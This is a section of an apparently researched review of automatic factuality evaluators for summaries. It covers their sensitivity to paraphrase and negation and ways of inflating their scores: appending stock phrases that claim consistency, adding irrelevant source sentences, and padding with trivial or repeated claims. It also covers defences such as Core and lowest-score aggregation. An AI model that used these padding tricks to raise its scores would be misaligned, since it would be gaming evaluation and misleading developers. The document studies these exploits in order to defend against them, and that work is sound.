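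The comparison somewhat understates how sensitive the evaluators are to facts relative to wording, because a correction changes a few words and a paraphrase changes nearly all of them. Suppose an evaluator averages its scores over a five-sentence summary. Correcting one bad sentence might raise that sentence's score from 0.1 to 0.9, which raises the average by 0.16. A paraphrase that lowers every sentence's score by 0.16 cancels this gain, even though the correction changed one sentence's score five times as much as the paraphrase changed any sentence's score. Equal shifts in the summary score therefore do not show equal sensitivity to facts and wording, but they still matter to anyone ranking summarisers, since the ranking uses the average.

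The corrections and the rewrites both start from flawed summaries. When a rewrite lowers a flawed summary's score, the evaluator moves closer to the right verdict even though the facts haven't changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that evaluators are unstable, but it reveals little about how often they wrongly reject accurate paraphrases.

### Do the two negated sentences mean the same?

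MiniCheck and UniEval were especially sensitive to negation. Ramprasad and Wallace give this pair as an example of a rewrite that often lowers the score:

- "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day."
- The same person "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought."

The first sentence says that the author believed the test was on a certain day and that it was not on that day. The second sentence still conveys both claims. "The day they thought" presupposes that the author had a day in mind, and "did not realize" normally commits the speaker to what follows it, which here is that the test was not on that day. The second sentence adds that the author was unaware of the mistake, but this already follows from the author's mistaken belief.

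Suppose the source reads, "I thought my ACT was on the 14th, but it was on the 7th." An ordinary listener would accept both sentences after "According to the source", so by Rashkin's test they should get the same verdict.

The rewrite is also hard to follow. It has two negations and moves the author's belief from the main verb into a phrase at the end, so many people would need to read it twice. A lower score may come from misreading the logic rather than from favoring copied words. This is still an error, but a developer would fix it differently.

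It is difficult to reword a claim as a negation without changing its meaning. For the ferry claim, a natural attempt would be "The company did not keep its last remaining ferry beyond 2019." The source supports this, but the sentence would also be true if the ferry had sunk rather than been sold. Losing information in this way does not change the correct verdict when the source supports the original claim, because the source also supports anything that follows from it. But if the original is false, a vaguer version can leave out the false part. Ramprasad and Wallace started from false summaries, so some of their rewrites may have changed the correct verdict.

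### Seven edits on long documents

Mujahid and colleagues repeated the test on long documents, using GPT-4o to make seven kinds of edit and scoring the results with six evaluators. The summaries came from three datasets, whose sources are science fiction stories (averaging 5,200 tokens), European human rights judgments (14,357) and sets of computer science papers (16,341). Two of the evaluators are versions of SummaC, the trained SummaC-Conv and the simpler SummaC-ZS. Another, BARTScore, which the earlier studies did not include, measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

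The largest movements were on the legal summaries. These are average scores for the originals and for five of the edits:

| Evaluator | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Synonyms | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
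| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Mujahid and colleagues describe UniEval as sensitive to most edits in one place and as relatively robust in another. The averages support the second description. Apart from negation, no rewording moved the average score of UniEval or MiniCheck by more than 0.04 on any of the three datasets. Mujahid and colleagues also describe SummaC as both moderate and unreliable, and which description fits depends on the dataset. Apart from negation, rewording moved SummaC-Conv by up to 0.12 on the legal summaries but by only about 0.01 on the other two datasets.

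AlignScore's average fell by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries. In Ramprasad and Wallace's 2024 version, a real correction typically raised scores by around 0.1 to 0.15, though on different, shorter texts. AlignScore was steadier on the scientific and fiction summaries, but its averages there started at 0.21 and 0.18 and had little room to fall.

Negation lowered scores much more. UniEval's average dropped from 0.73 to 0.32 on the scientific summaries and from 0.68 to 0.32 on the stories, and MiniCheck lost about 40 to 50 per cent of its score on every dataset. Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar effect for the same two evaluators on short texts. The evaluators may handle negation badly, or GPT-4o may have changed the meaning when it rewrote the summaries. A model that rewrites a whole legal summary with negations has many chances to reverse something by accident, and nobody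 checked the results. The ACT example suggests that the evaluators cause at least part of the drop, but one good pair isn't enough to show how much.

Simplifying the legal summaries raised the averages of every evaluator except BARTScore. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because Mujahid and colleagues average the scores over sentences. For example, a summary averages 0.5 if it has one long sentence that states three supported facts and scores 0.9, and one unsupported sentence that scores 0.1. If a rewriter splits the long sentence into three that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7, even though the facts and the evaluator's judgment of them are the same. Splitting could also help for a better reason, since each short sentence needs less evidence. Either way, a writer could split sentences to raise a score. Simplifying the stories did not produce the same rise, however, and slightly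 lowered three of the averages.

None of these summaries has a human label or a corrected version, so it is hard to tell whether UniEval's stability is a strength. Its average scores were high for nearly everything except the negated summaries, so it may be stable only because it scores most summaries highly.

### When the search loses the evidence

MiniCheck also had an advantage in this experiment because it received the whole document, while the other evaluators received only short snippets that a search step had picked for each summary sentence. Rewording a sentence can change which snippets the search returns, and if the right passage is missing, even a perfect evaluator will reject the claim.

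For an evaluator that rejects every claim when it lacks the evidence,

TPR = (share of supported claims whose evidence the search finds) × (TPR when the evidence is present).

If the search finds the evidence for 95 per cent of supported claims and the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of those, the TPR is 85.5 per cent. If rewording reduces the search's success to 80 per cent, the TPR falls to 72 per cent, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Less successful searches could explain part of AlignScore's drop on paraphrased legal summaries.

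Search models depend heavily on wording. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested models that rank passages by their similarity to a query. Each item has an opening text and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small error. In an item about the Telegraph Act, the true continuation gives "Telegraph Bill" as a possible name for the bill on its way through Parliament, and a false one gives "Wireless Bill". For the items that a model got right, GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuation to look as unlike the opening text as possible. Accuracy on those items then fell from 100 to about 30 per cent for both models tested.

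The experiment shows convincingly that similarity outweighs truth in these models, but not that an evaluator's search step would lose 70 per cent of its evidence after an ordinary paraphrase. One of the two models, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, had originally been right on only 33 per cent of all items, when guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. Many of its correct answers were therefore probably luck, and almost any change to the options would have undone them. GPT-4.1 also reworded only the true continuation to make it less similar to the query, and left the three false ones unchanged.

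*When Claims Evolve* (2025) studies a more practical setting, claim matching, in which a system checks whether fact-checkers have already dealt with a claim. Widely used search models were highly sensitive to the kinds of edits people make when they repost a claim, and adding a second, stronger model to reorder the results only partly fixed this.

### How often verdicts flip

The average score can stay the same even when many verdicts change. If half of the rewrites gain 0.3 and the other half lose 0.3, the average change is zero. Neither Ramprasad and Wallace nor Mujahid and colleagues report how many verdicts flipped. The best source on flipped verdicts is a study of entailment models, the component SummaC depends on.

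For *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) collected 1,126 pairs in which a paraphrasing model had reworded the premise, the hypothesis or both. Crowd workers approved every paraphrase, and the researchers then removed the 52 cases in which a small shift in meaning might have changed the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Verdicts flipped (%) |
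|---|---|---|---|
| Word-average model | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

RoBERTa lost 1.2 points of accuracy but flipped 8 per cent of its verdicts. Verma and colleagues give enough detail to work out why accuracy fell so little. The model changed 5.5 per cent of its correct answers (4.6 per cent of all pairs) and 20.9 per cent of its wrong ones (3.4 per cent of all pairs), so the newly correct answers offset most of the new errors. BERT became slightly more accurate while flipping almost one verdict in ten.

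The models changed their predictions 4 to 6 percentage points more often when the paraphraser rewrote both the premise and the hypothesis than when it rewrote only one. Higher accuracy did not guarantee stability, since GPT-3 was much more accurate than BERT but changed its predictions slightly more often.

More recently, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested how 11 open models that read both text and images judge claims about the tables and figures in scientific papers. They paired each claim with the original image, which supports it, and an altered image, which refutes it. A language model then rewrote the claims with the kinds of edits researchers use such models to make to their papers. Each model judged each pair ten times, and its score was the share of "support" answers.

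Accuracy hardly changed for most models, and flip rates were mostly below 15 per cent. Some of the flips may be random, since the models' answers can differ between runs even on identical text. Correcting grammar had almost no effect on the scores, but rewriting claims in a more cautious tone raised the "support" score for every model, by 0.02 to 0.06 when the image supported the claim and by 0.02 to 0.09 when the image refuted it. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "approximately", had a smaller effect in the same direction. Rewriting claims to impress reviewers tended to lower the scores. Few of these shifts flipped a verdict, because most scores were already close to 0 or 1.

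Hedging therefore raises scores for false claims, which is what somebody gaming an evaluator would want. But it is doubtful whether hedging preserves meaning, because "about 46.6 per cent" is a weaker claim than "46.6 per cent" and so deserves a slightly higher score. Wu, Ho and colleagues removed the rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons, and the scores still shifted. Their filter follows fixed rules, though, and they accept that it can't catch every change of meaning.

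### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

The value of all these experiments depends on the rewrites, and the studies differ greatly in how carefully people checked them.

| Study | Rewriter | Human check | Verdict flips reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Synonyms and back-translation | About 100 read, 34% valid | No |
| Verma and colleagues | T5 paraphraser | Every paraphrase | Yes |
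| Ramprasad and Wallace | GPT-4 | Some examples | No |
| Wu, Zeng and Ding | GPT-4.1 | 50 cases | Only for items first answered correctly |
| Mujahid and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | No |
| Wu, Ho and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 282 claims, 81.8% consistent | Yes |

Verma and colleagues' paraphraser produced 2,449 sentences that differed enough from the originals, and crowd workers approved 1,350 of them, or 55 per cent. The rest were ungrammatical or too far from the original meaning, so an unchecked set might contain a similar share of faulty paraphrases.

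Newer language models write better paraphrases, but they still sometimes change the meaning. In the check by Wu, Ho and colleagues, researchers judged that 18 per cent of the rewrites did not match the original. That share is larger than most of the flip rates, so altered meanings could in principle account for most of the flips. However, the check concentrated on the riskier kinds of rewrite, including the cautious and persuasive ones, and left out plain grammar correction. The four annotators also often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning (κ = 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

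The most trustworthy flip rate for transformer models is the 8 to 10 per cent from Verma and colleagues, but those models are several generations old. None of these studies measured a flip rate for AlignScore, UniEval or MiniCheck on rewrites that people had checked individually.

### Training on paraphrases

If evaluators reject paraphrases because their training data contained few of them, adding more should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with FactCC. They trained one version on about half of the original data, then added either reference summaries, which are heavily reworded, or claims edited by rules, or both. The rules swap in antonyms, change numbers and names, or cut phrases. The reference summaries came with some false versions, made with FactCC's older rules, which do not use antonyms.

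The table gives the share of reference sentences each version accepted, and the share it rejected after a program replaced a word with its antonym. The last column is the average of the two.

| Added training data | Reference sentences accepted (%) | Antonym versions rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 48.1 | 51.1 |
| Rule-based edits | 58.1 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| Reference summaries | 78.1 | 27.4 | 52.7 |
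| Both | 75.1 | 82.7 | 78.9 |

Reference summaries alone made FactCC accept many more paraphrases, but also many more false claims. The average barely changed, so the evaluator had mostly become more lenient. Rule-based edits alone improved both columns, but added only about 4 points on the reference sentences. Only the combination made large gains in both. This makes sense because an evaluator needs separate examples to learn that a large change in wording can preserve the meaning and that changing one word can reverse it.

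The gains on antonyms are probably optimistic, because the same rules produced the training and test edits. On summaries from XSum, where nearly all the claims use new wording, adding the reference summaries to the training data reduced accuracy from 65 to 49 per cent. Adding both kinds of data brought it back to 63 per cent. The remedy worked for paraphrases like those in the training data but did not help with a different style of summary.

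The other evidence that training on paraphrases helps is indirect. The version of DAE that Chen and colleagues tested was trained on a paraphrase corpus, and it accepted more of the reference sentences (78 per cent) than of the copied ones (67 per cent). MiniCheck was trained on documents that GPT-4 had paraphrased, and it was very stable under ordinary rewording in Mujahid and colleagues' test. But UniEval was about equally stable without such training, and MiniCheck still had trouble with negation.

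### Choosing the best of several rewrites

Most of these experiments use one rewrite of each kind and report the average change in score. Someone who wants a higher score would make several rewrites and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose that rewording changes an evaluator's score at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of ten rewrites would then score about 0.15 above the original, roughly the increase that Ramprasad and Wallace's evaluators gave for a real correction. An evaluator that looks unbiased on average can therefore still be easy to exploit if its scores are noisy.

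Thorne and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. One of their methods searches for rewording rules that change a particular model's predictions, then applies those rules to new claims. The six systems' average shortfall rose from 45 points on unmodified claims to 58 on the reworded ones, but only 62.5 per cent of the rewrites were valid. A search for rewrites that change a verdict will also find some that change the meaning, so an attacker or experimenter has to check each successful rewrite by hand. Wu, Ho and colleagues leave open whether the stability they found would hold for rewrites chosen to fool the evaluator.

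## Raising a score by adding text

Padding is an easier way to game a score than rewording, because the writer can leave the flawed summary unchanged and add text that scores well.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested padding directly. Godbole and Jia describe the result as gaming by "meaning-preserving edits", which is slightly misleading because Ramprasad and Wallace deliberately inflated scores only by adding text. Their harmless rewrites also changed the scores, but they did not search for paraphrases that would raise them.

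### Phrases from high-scoring summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace first took the top fifth of summaries by each evaluator's score and used TF-IDF to find two-word sequences that were unusually common in them. TF-IDF gives more weight to terms that are frequent in some texts and rare in the rest. The 100 highest-ranked sequences included "the document" and "document discusses".

The first phrase, "The document discusses", isn't a complete sentence. The second phrase is a claim that the summary is faithful. Its wording varied between evaluators, and for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv it was "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

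Ramprasad and Wallace tested each phrase alone in place of the summary and appended to it, which made four conditions. They scored every version against the same source and subtracted the original summary's score.

SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the phrases alone more than 0.2 higher than the summaries they replaced. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a human correction did. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed. Ramprasad and Wallace do not list QuestEval as gameable, probably because it generates questions about the nouns in a summary, and a news article contains no answer to a question about "the summary".

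They also tried adding a platitude about complex topics and a qualifier, "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." They conclude that qualifiers, like assertions, can game most specialised evaluators. An added sentence can therefore work even if it casts mild doubt on the summary, as this qualifier does.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared these gains with the benefit of using a better summariser. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored higher than smaller ones such as Llama-7B and BART, but adding a fixed phrase often raised scores by more than that difference. The comparison assumes that the larger models' summaries are more faithful, which Ramprasad and Wallace base on earlier studies. If so, a developer could make a weak summariser outscore a stronger one by adding the same three words to every summary.

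Testing many phrases on each evaluator and keeping the best would probably raise scores further, but Ramprasad and Wallace did not try this.

### How much averaging explains

Like SummaC and UniEval, AlignScore averages its sentence scores. Each sentence's score is its highest across chunks of about 350 tokens (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). A Russian version works the same way (*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian*, 2025). MiniCheck checks one sentence at a time, so its users have to choose how to combine the scores for a longer text.

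If a summary has *n* sentences with a mean score of *m*, adding a sentence that scores *s* changes the mean by

gain = (s − m) / (n + 1).

Any sentence that scores above the current mean raises it, even if the evaluator has scored every sentence correctly.

Ramprasad and Wallace give an example for each of the four gameable evaluators and say they cherry-picked the examples in their main text. Each example is a one-sentence summary with one phrase added to the end. The last column below is the plain average of the two separate scores.

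| Evaluator | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.493 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.735 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.630 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.625 |

Averaging explains the MiniCheck and UniEval examples. In the MiniCheck example, the summary's claim that water has a "structural memory" could still score 0.005 after padding, because an added sentence scoring 0.975 would raise the mean to 0.49.

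Averaging alone can't explain the AlignScore example. Even a perfect score for the second sentence would give an average of only (0.33 + 1) / 2 = 0.665, but the padded summary scored 0.76. If AlignScore averaged the two sentences, the first sentence's score must have risen from 0.33 to at least 0.52. By the same reasoning, the first sentence's score in the SummaC-Conv example must have risen from 0.26 to at least 0.70.

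In the AlignScore example, the cause may be a full stop. The original summary has none, but the padded version needs one before the phrase. AlignScore can be very sensitive to punctuation. Wang and colleagues found that a claim about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains scored 0.98 with "2,000 ft" and 0.02 with "2000 ft". Scoring the summary again with only the full stop added would show whether the phrase mattered. A full stop cannot explain the SummaC-Conv result, because that summary ended in one both times. Perhaps the summary and the phrase were scored as one text, so the phrase changed the score of the words before it.

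Averaging seems to explain most of the increase in score. For a one-sentence summary, the formula predicts that appending a phrase raises the score half as much as the phrase alone does. The reported average gains roughly match this prediction, at 0.1 to 0.15 for the appended phrase and above 0.2 for the phrase alone.

The UniEval, AlignScore and SummaC-Conv examples cross the usual threshold of 0.5, so their verdicts change to "supported". The MiniCheck example reaches only 0.49, but if the scores are averaged, adding the phrase a second time would raise it to 0.66. Ramprasad and Wallace do not give human labels for these examples, so some of the new verdicts may be correct. For instance, the AlignScore summary gives the correct British release date for the PlayStation 4, and its source may well have supported that date.

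### Adding a true sentence from the source

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested a less artificial kind of padding. For each inaccurate GenAudit summary from their rewriting experiment, they prompted GPT-4 to add the source sentence least relevant to the summary. The source fully supports the added sentence, but the summary's errors remain.

All the evaluators except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini gave disproportionately high scores to summaries with an irrelevant sentence added. In many cases, adding the sentence raised the score as much as a human correction did, or more. Ramprasad and Wallace accept that the added sentence is consistent with the source, but argue that it should not make the summary score higher than the corrected version.

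Averaging alone would not produce gains this large. Suppose an evaluator gives every supported sentence the same high score, *b*. Correcting all the errors in a summary of *n* sentences raises its mean score from *m* to *b*, a gain of *b* − *m*. Adding one supported sentence instead raises the mean by (*b* − *m*) / (*n* + 1), which is half as much for a one-sentence summary and a fifth as much for a four-sentence one.

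The added sentence can match a correction only if the evaluator also scores some sentences inaccurately. It may give too little credit for the correction, or score copied sentences higher than accurate paraphrases. Suppose a summary has three accurate paraphrases that score 0.7 each and one false sentence that scores 0.3, for a mean of 0.60. If correcting the false sentence raises its score only to 0.6, the mean rises to 0.675. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.99 instead raises the mean to 0.678, even though the false sentence remains. The earlier experiments found both faults in some evaluators.

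### Are these fair tests?

One objection is that nobody designed these evaluators for such inputs. A summariser would not normally write "The document discusses" and stop, so a strange score for that phrase may be poor evidence of how the evaluators score ordinary summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present factuality metrics as working on any document-summary pair.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a tool can be useful within a limited range even if its makers oversell it. The objection is reasonable when researchers compare ordinary summarisers and nobody is trying to game the metric. It is much weaker when a developer trains a model on the score, since the model can learn to produce unusual text if such text scores well. The objection also doesn't apply to the added source sentence, because summaries often contain sentences copied from their sources.

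The assertion phrase makes a factual claim, although Ramprasad and Wallace describe it as having no factual content. The version for UniEval, "The claim is consistent with the information the document discusses", is false if the summary is false, so appending it to an inaccurate summary adds a second error. The version with "entails" literally means that the document's information follows from the summary, which is false of almost any summary that leaves something out.

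This objection is right about the label "content-free", but it strengthens the case against the evaluators. Adding the phrase to a false summary should lower the score or leave it unchanged if the phrase counts as a claim, and should have no effect if it is only framing. Rashkin's test also gives no reason to raise the score. A news article contains no information about the accuracy of a later summary, so "According to the article, the summary is consistent with it" fails the test whether or not the summary is accurate.

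The scores for the phrases alone are harder to interpret. Without a preceding summary, "the claim" can refer only to its own sentence, so there is nothing to check. "The document discusses" could count as trivially true, since every document discusses something. On that reading, MiniCheck's score of 0.98 for the phrase is defensible, and the problem is that a trivial truth can offset a false claim.

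### Repeated and trivial claims

Factual precision, the share of a response's claims that have support, can also be raised by adding text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They describe how a model can raise its score by stating things that are true of almost anyone, or by paraphrasing whichever fact is most likely to be right.

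In the earlier example, 6 of the response's 10 claims are supported. If the writer adds *k* trivial true claims, factual precision becomes (6 + *k*) / (10 + *k*).

| Change to the response | Supported claims | All claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| One error corrected | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Four trivial claims added | 10 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Ten trivial claims added | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |

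Four trivial claims are worth slightly more than one correction.

F1@K makes the problem worse because it also rewards a response for its number of supported claims. With K = 20, the original response has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.3 and an F1@K of 0.40. Adding ten trivial claims raises precision and recall to 0.8 each, which doubles F1@K to 0.80.

Jiang and colleagues tested how far padding could go by training models to do it. They wrote trivial and repetitive biographies of five people by hand, had a language model generate more in the same styles, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 to imitate them. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a factual precision of 54.0 per cent on FActScore. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2 per cent after learning to write trivial biographies, but only 35.4 per cent after learning to write repetitive ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that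 repetition is harder because a model has to know something about the person first.

In another experiment, accurate claims from a biography each had a 50% chance of being falsified by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting claims were merged into a new biography, and sentences from the padding models were added. The falsified biography needed fewer than ten added sentences to score higher than the original on FActScore.

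### How Core filters claims

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Core, which runs after the metric splits a response into claims and before it checks them. Core keeps the most informative set of claims it can find in which no claim follows from another.

An entailment model first compares every pair of claims. If either claim entails the other, Core keeps at most one of them. This removes exact repeats and any paraphrases the model detects.

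Core then weights each claim by how surprising it is. The user supplies statements that are true of nearly everything in the domain. For biographies these include "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X has some abilities". Another model estimates the probability of the claim *c* given each of these statements *h*, and the weight is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h).

With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 3.0. Core subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the weights of the most obvious claims become negative and Core drops them.

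The selection itself is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it does not. Core chooses the values that

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* entails claim *j* or the reverse.

The splitting step sometimes adds claims that aren't in the text, so a further constraint requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from.

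In the example with ten trivial claims, a perfect filter would remove all ten and return the score to 6 out of 10. The weights also prevent a model from raising its score by covering every possibility. If a response says that a coin landed both heads and tails, the splitting step can produce "heads" and "tails" as separate claims, one of which must be true. Core's weights favour the combined claim because it is less probable, so the response scores 0 instead of 50 per cent.

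The table gives factual precision, in per cent, for Mistral's ordinary responses and for the versions trained to pad.

| Domain and metric | Core | Ordinary | Trivial | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | Without | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Biographies, FActScore | With | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | Without | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| Biographies, SAFE | With | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |
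| Medical questions, SAFE | Without | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Medical questions, SAFE | With | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

SAFE's relevance filter did not stop the padding, presumably because "Biden is a human" is relevant to a biography of Biden. Core stopped it in every domain Jiang and colleagues tried. Core also lowered the scores of ordinary responses, slightly for biographies but by 12 points for medical questions.

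The test was fairly easy for Core, however. The trivial biographies state that people exist, breathe and have certain abilities, and Core filters such claims using a list of nearly the same statements. A writer who knew the list could choose other dull facts. Jiang and colleagues also found that swapping the entailment model hardly changed the scores of ordinary responses. But a padded response's score depends much more on whether the model recognises paraphrases, and entailment models often give different verdicts when the wording changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core cannot guard against every kind of padding.

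Specific but irrelevant facts are harder to filter out. Five different true facts from a person's Wikipedia page are neither obvious nor repetitive, so they would pass both filters and raise a score from 6 out of 10 to 11 out of 15, or 0.73. Core has an optional check that gives irrelevant sentences a weight of zero, but it depends on another language model's judgment.

### Using the lowest score instead

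A simpler defence is to give a summary the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. If the evaluator scores each sentence separately, adding text cannot raise that lowest score. The table shows the SummaC example again, with sentence scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.

| Version of the summary | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Three supported sentences added, each scoring 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
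| Third sentence corrected, now scoring 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The lowest score also fits the definition of attribution better, because a text with even one unsupported detail is not attributable. Godbole and Jia apply this rule to human labels, counting a response as attributable only if all its claims are. *MiniCheck* uses the same rule to combine verdicts on the atomic facts in a claim.

When a summary is given the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, the evaluator's mistakes accumulate. If an evaluator accepts 90 per cent of supported sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will accept only 35 per cent of fully supported ten-sentence summaries (0.9¹⁰). Long, accurate summaries would then lose to short ones. The lowest score also doesn't show whether a summary has one error or ten, so it is a poor guide for ranking or training systems. A writer could still attach the padding to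 the false sentence with a comma, so that the evaluator scores both together.

Counting unsupported claims, instead of measuring their share of all claims, avoids some of these problems. Padding a response with supported claims doesn't change the count, and a response with ten errors scores worse than a response with one. But an empty response has no errors, so it would get a perfect score.

Since every rule has some easy exploit, benchmark makers should look for exploits before they publish results. *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can carry a changed fact through a scientific manuscript, does this with simple programs designed to cheat. One returns the manuscript unchanged, one returns an empty document, and others insert hedges without making any real changes. *EditPropBench* sets a statistical bound for each program in advance and runs these checks before interpreting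 any model's results. A similar check for a factuality metric could append a stock phrase, a true source sentence and ten copies of an obvious fact to summaries with known errors, then compare their scores with those of the corrected versions.

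## Are language-model judges harder to fool?

Of the six evaluators that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to fool. Its scores rose after real corrections but barely changed after harmless rewrites or added phrases.

GPT-4o-mini probably resists padding partly because it gives the whole summary a single score, so an extra sentence can't raise an average across sentences. If a developer used the same model to score each sentence separately and averaged the results, padding might work.

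The experiment was also a fairly easy test for GPT-4o-mini, because Ramprasad and Wallace did not search for text that this model overrates. It is unclear which model wrote the harmless rewrites. Ramprasad and Wallace name GPT-4 in the main text but GPT-4o-mini, the judge itself, in an appendix. If GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites, its stability is less impressive, because a model that accidentally changes the meaning while rewriting may well miss the same change when scoring.

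### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

A general language model has been trained on many facts about the world, so it may accept a claim because it is true, even if the source doesn't support it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini for this with ConflictBank, a dataset of factual claims from Wikipedia. Each claim comes with a false version, in which a detail has been replaced, and a document altered to agree with the false version.

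This gives four combinations of source and summary. The table uses George Harrison's birth year as an illustration.

| Condition | Source says | Summary says | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1943 | 1943 | Yes | Yes |
| b | 1953 | 1953 | Yes | No |
| c | 1943 | 1953 | No | No |
| d | 1953 | 1943 | No | Yes |

When the source is factual (a and c), the supported summary is also true, so a judge could rank the two summaries correctly from memory without reading the source. The judge has to prefer the false summary to rank them correctly when the source is counterfactual (b and d).

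The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller when the source was counterfactual than when it was factual (p < 0.001). The model also scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1 per cent of cases with a counterfactual source, compared with 0.2 per cent with a factual source.

A judge that relied only on memory would have preferred the true summary almost every time, so 3.1 per cent is a low error rate. Some of those errors may not come from memory, since the true summary would have had some support if the altered document still contained traces of the original fact. Ramprasad and Wallace did not give the other evaluators this test, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini relies on memory more than those evaluators do.

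Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, report a much larger failure. They compared GPT-4o-mini with their own verifier on claims from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. About half of the claims were attributable to the source provided. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) of 48.6, compared with 82.7 for their verifier. They argue that GPT-4o-mini relies on memorized knowledge rather than the source when a claim sounds right.

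That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini scored only 34.0 on HaluEval, another balanced dataset, where an evaluator that always gives the same verdict would score 33.3. Its problem may therefore have been the long structured prompt that Yuan and colleagues used. In Zhang's experiments, GPT-4.1 judged about 97 per cent of TruthfulQA answers correctly, although the supported answers were exact copies of the reference.

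### Answers that get worse step by step

A judge that is unaffected by harmless edits is useful only if it also detects harmful ones. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo had the same trouble as the specialised evaluators with accurate paraphrases and with errors in copied wording, which is a reason to doubt that language-model judges do both.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer to make version A0. A program then listed the names, quantities and other details in A0, dropped those that also appeared in the question, and divided the most important of the rest into four groups. The model changed one more group in each version, from A1, with the fewest errors, to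 A4, with the most. In an answer about American independence, A1 moves the date of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

Gharsallah and colleagues had six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, judge the 500 answers against a reference. They compared these judges with methods that check individual claims. One such method, RAGAS, uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into claims, checks the claims against each other and computes an F1 score. A variant that needs less compute uses an entailment model for the checking. A perfect method's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the level of error.

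| Method | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims and entailment | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Kendall's tau depends only on whether the scores put the answers in the right order. Llama 3.3 gives the fairest comparison because it appears in both designs, and it tracked the errors better when it only split the text into claims. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the judges, so the results don't contradict Ramprasad and Wallace's.

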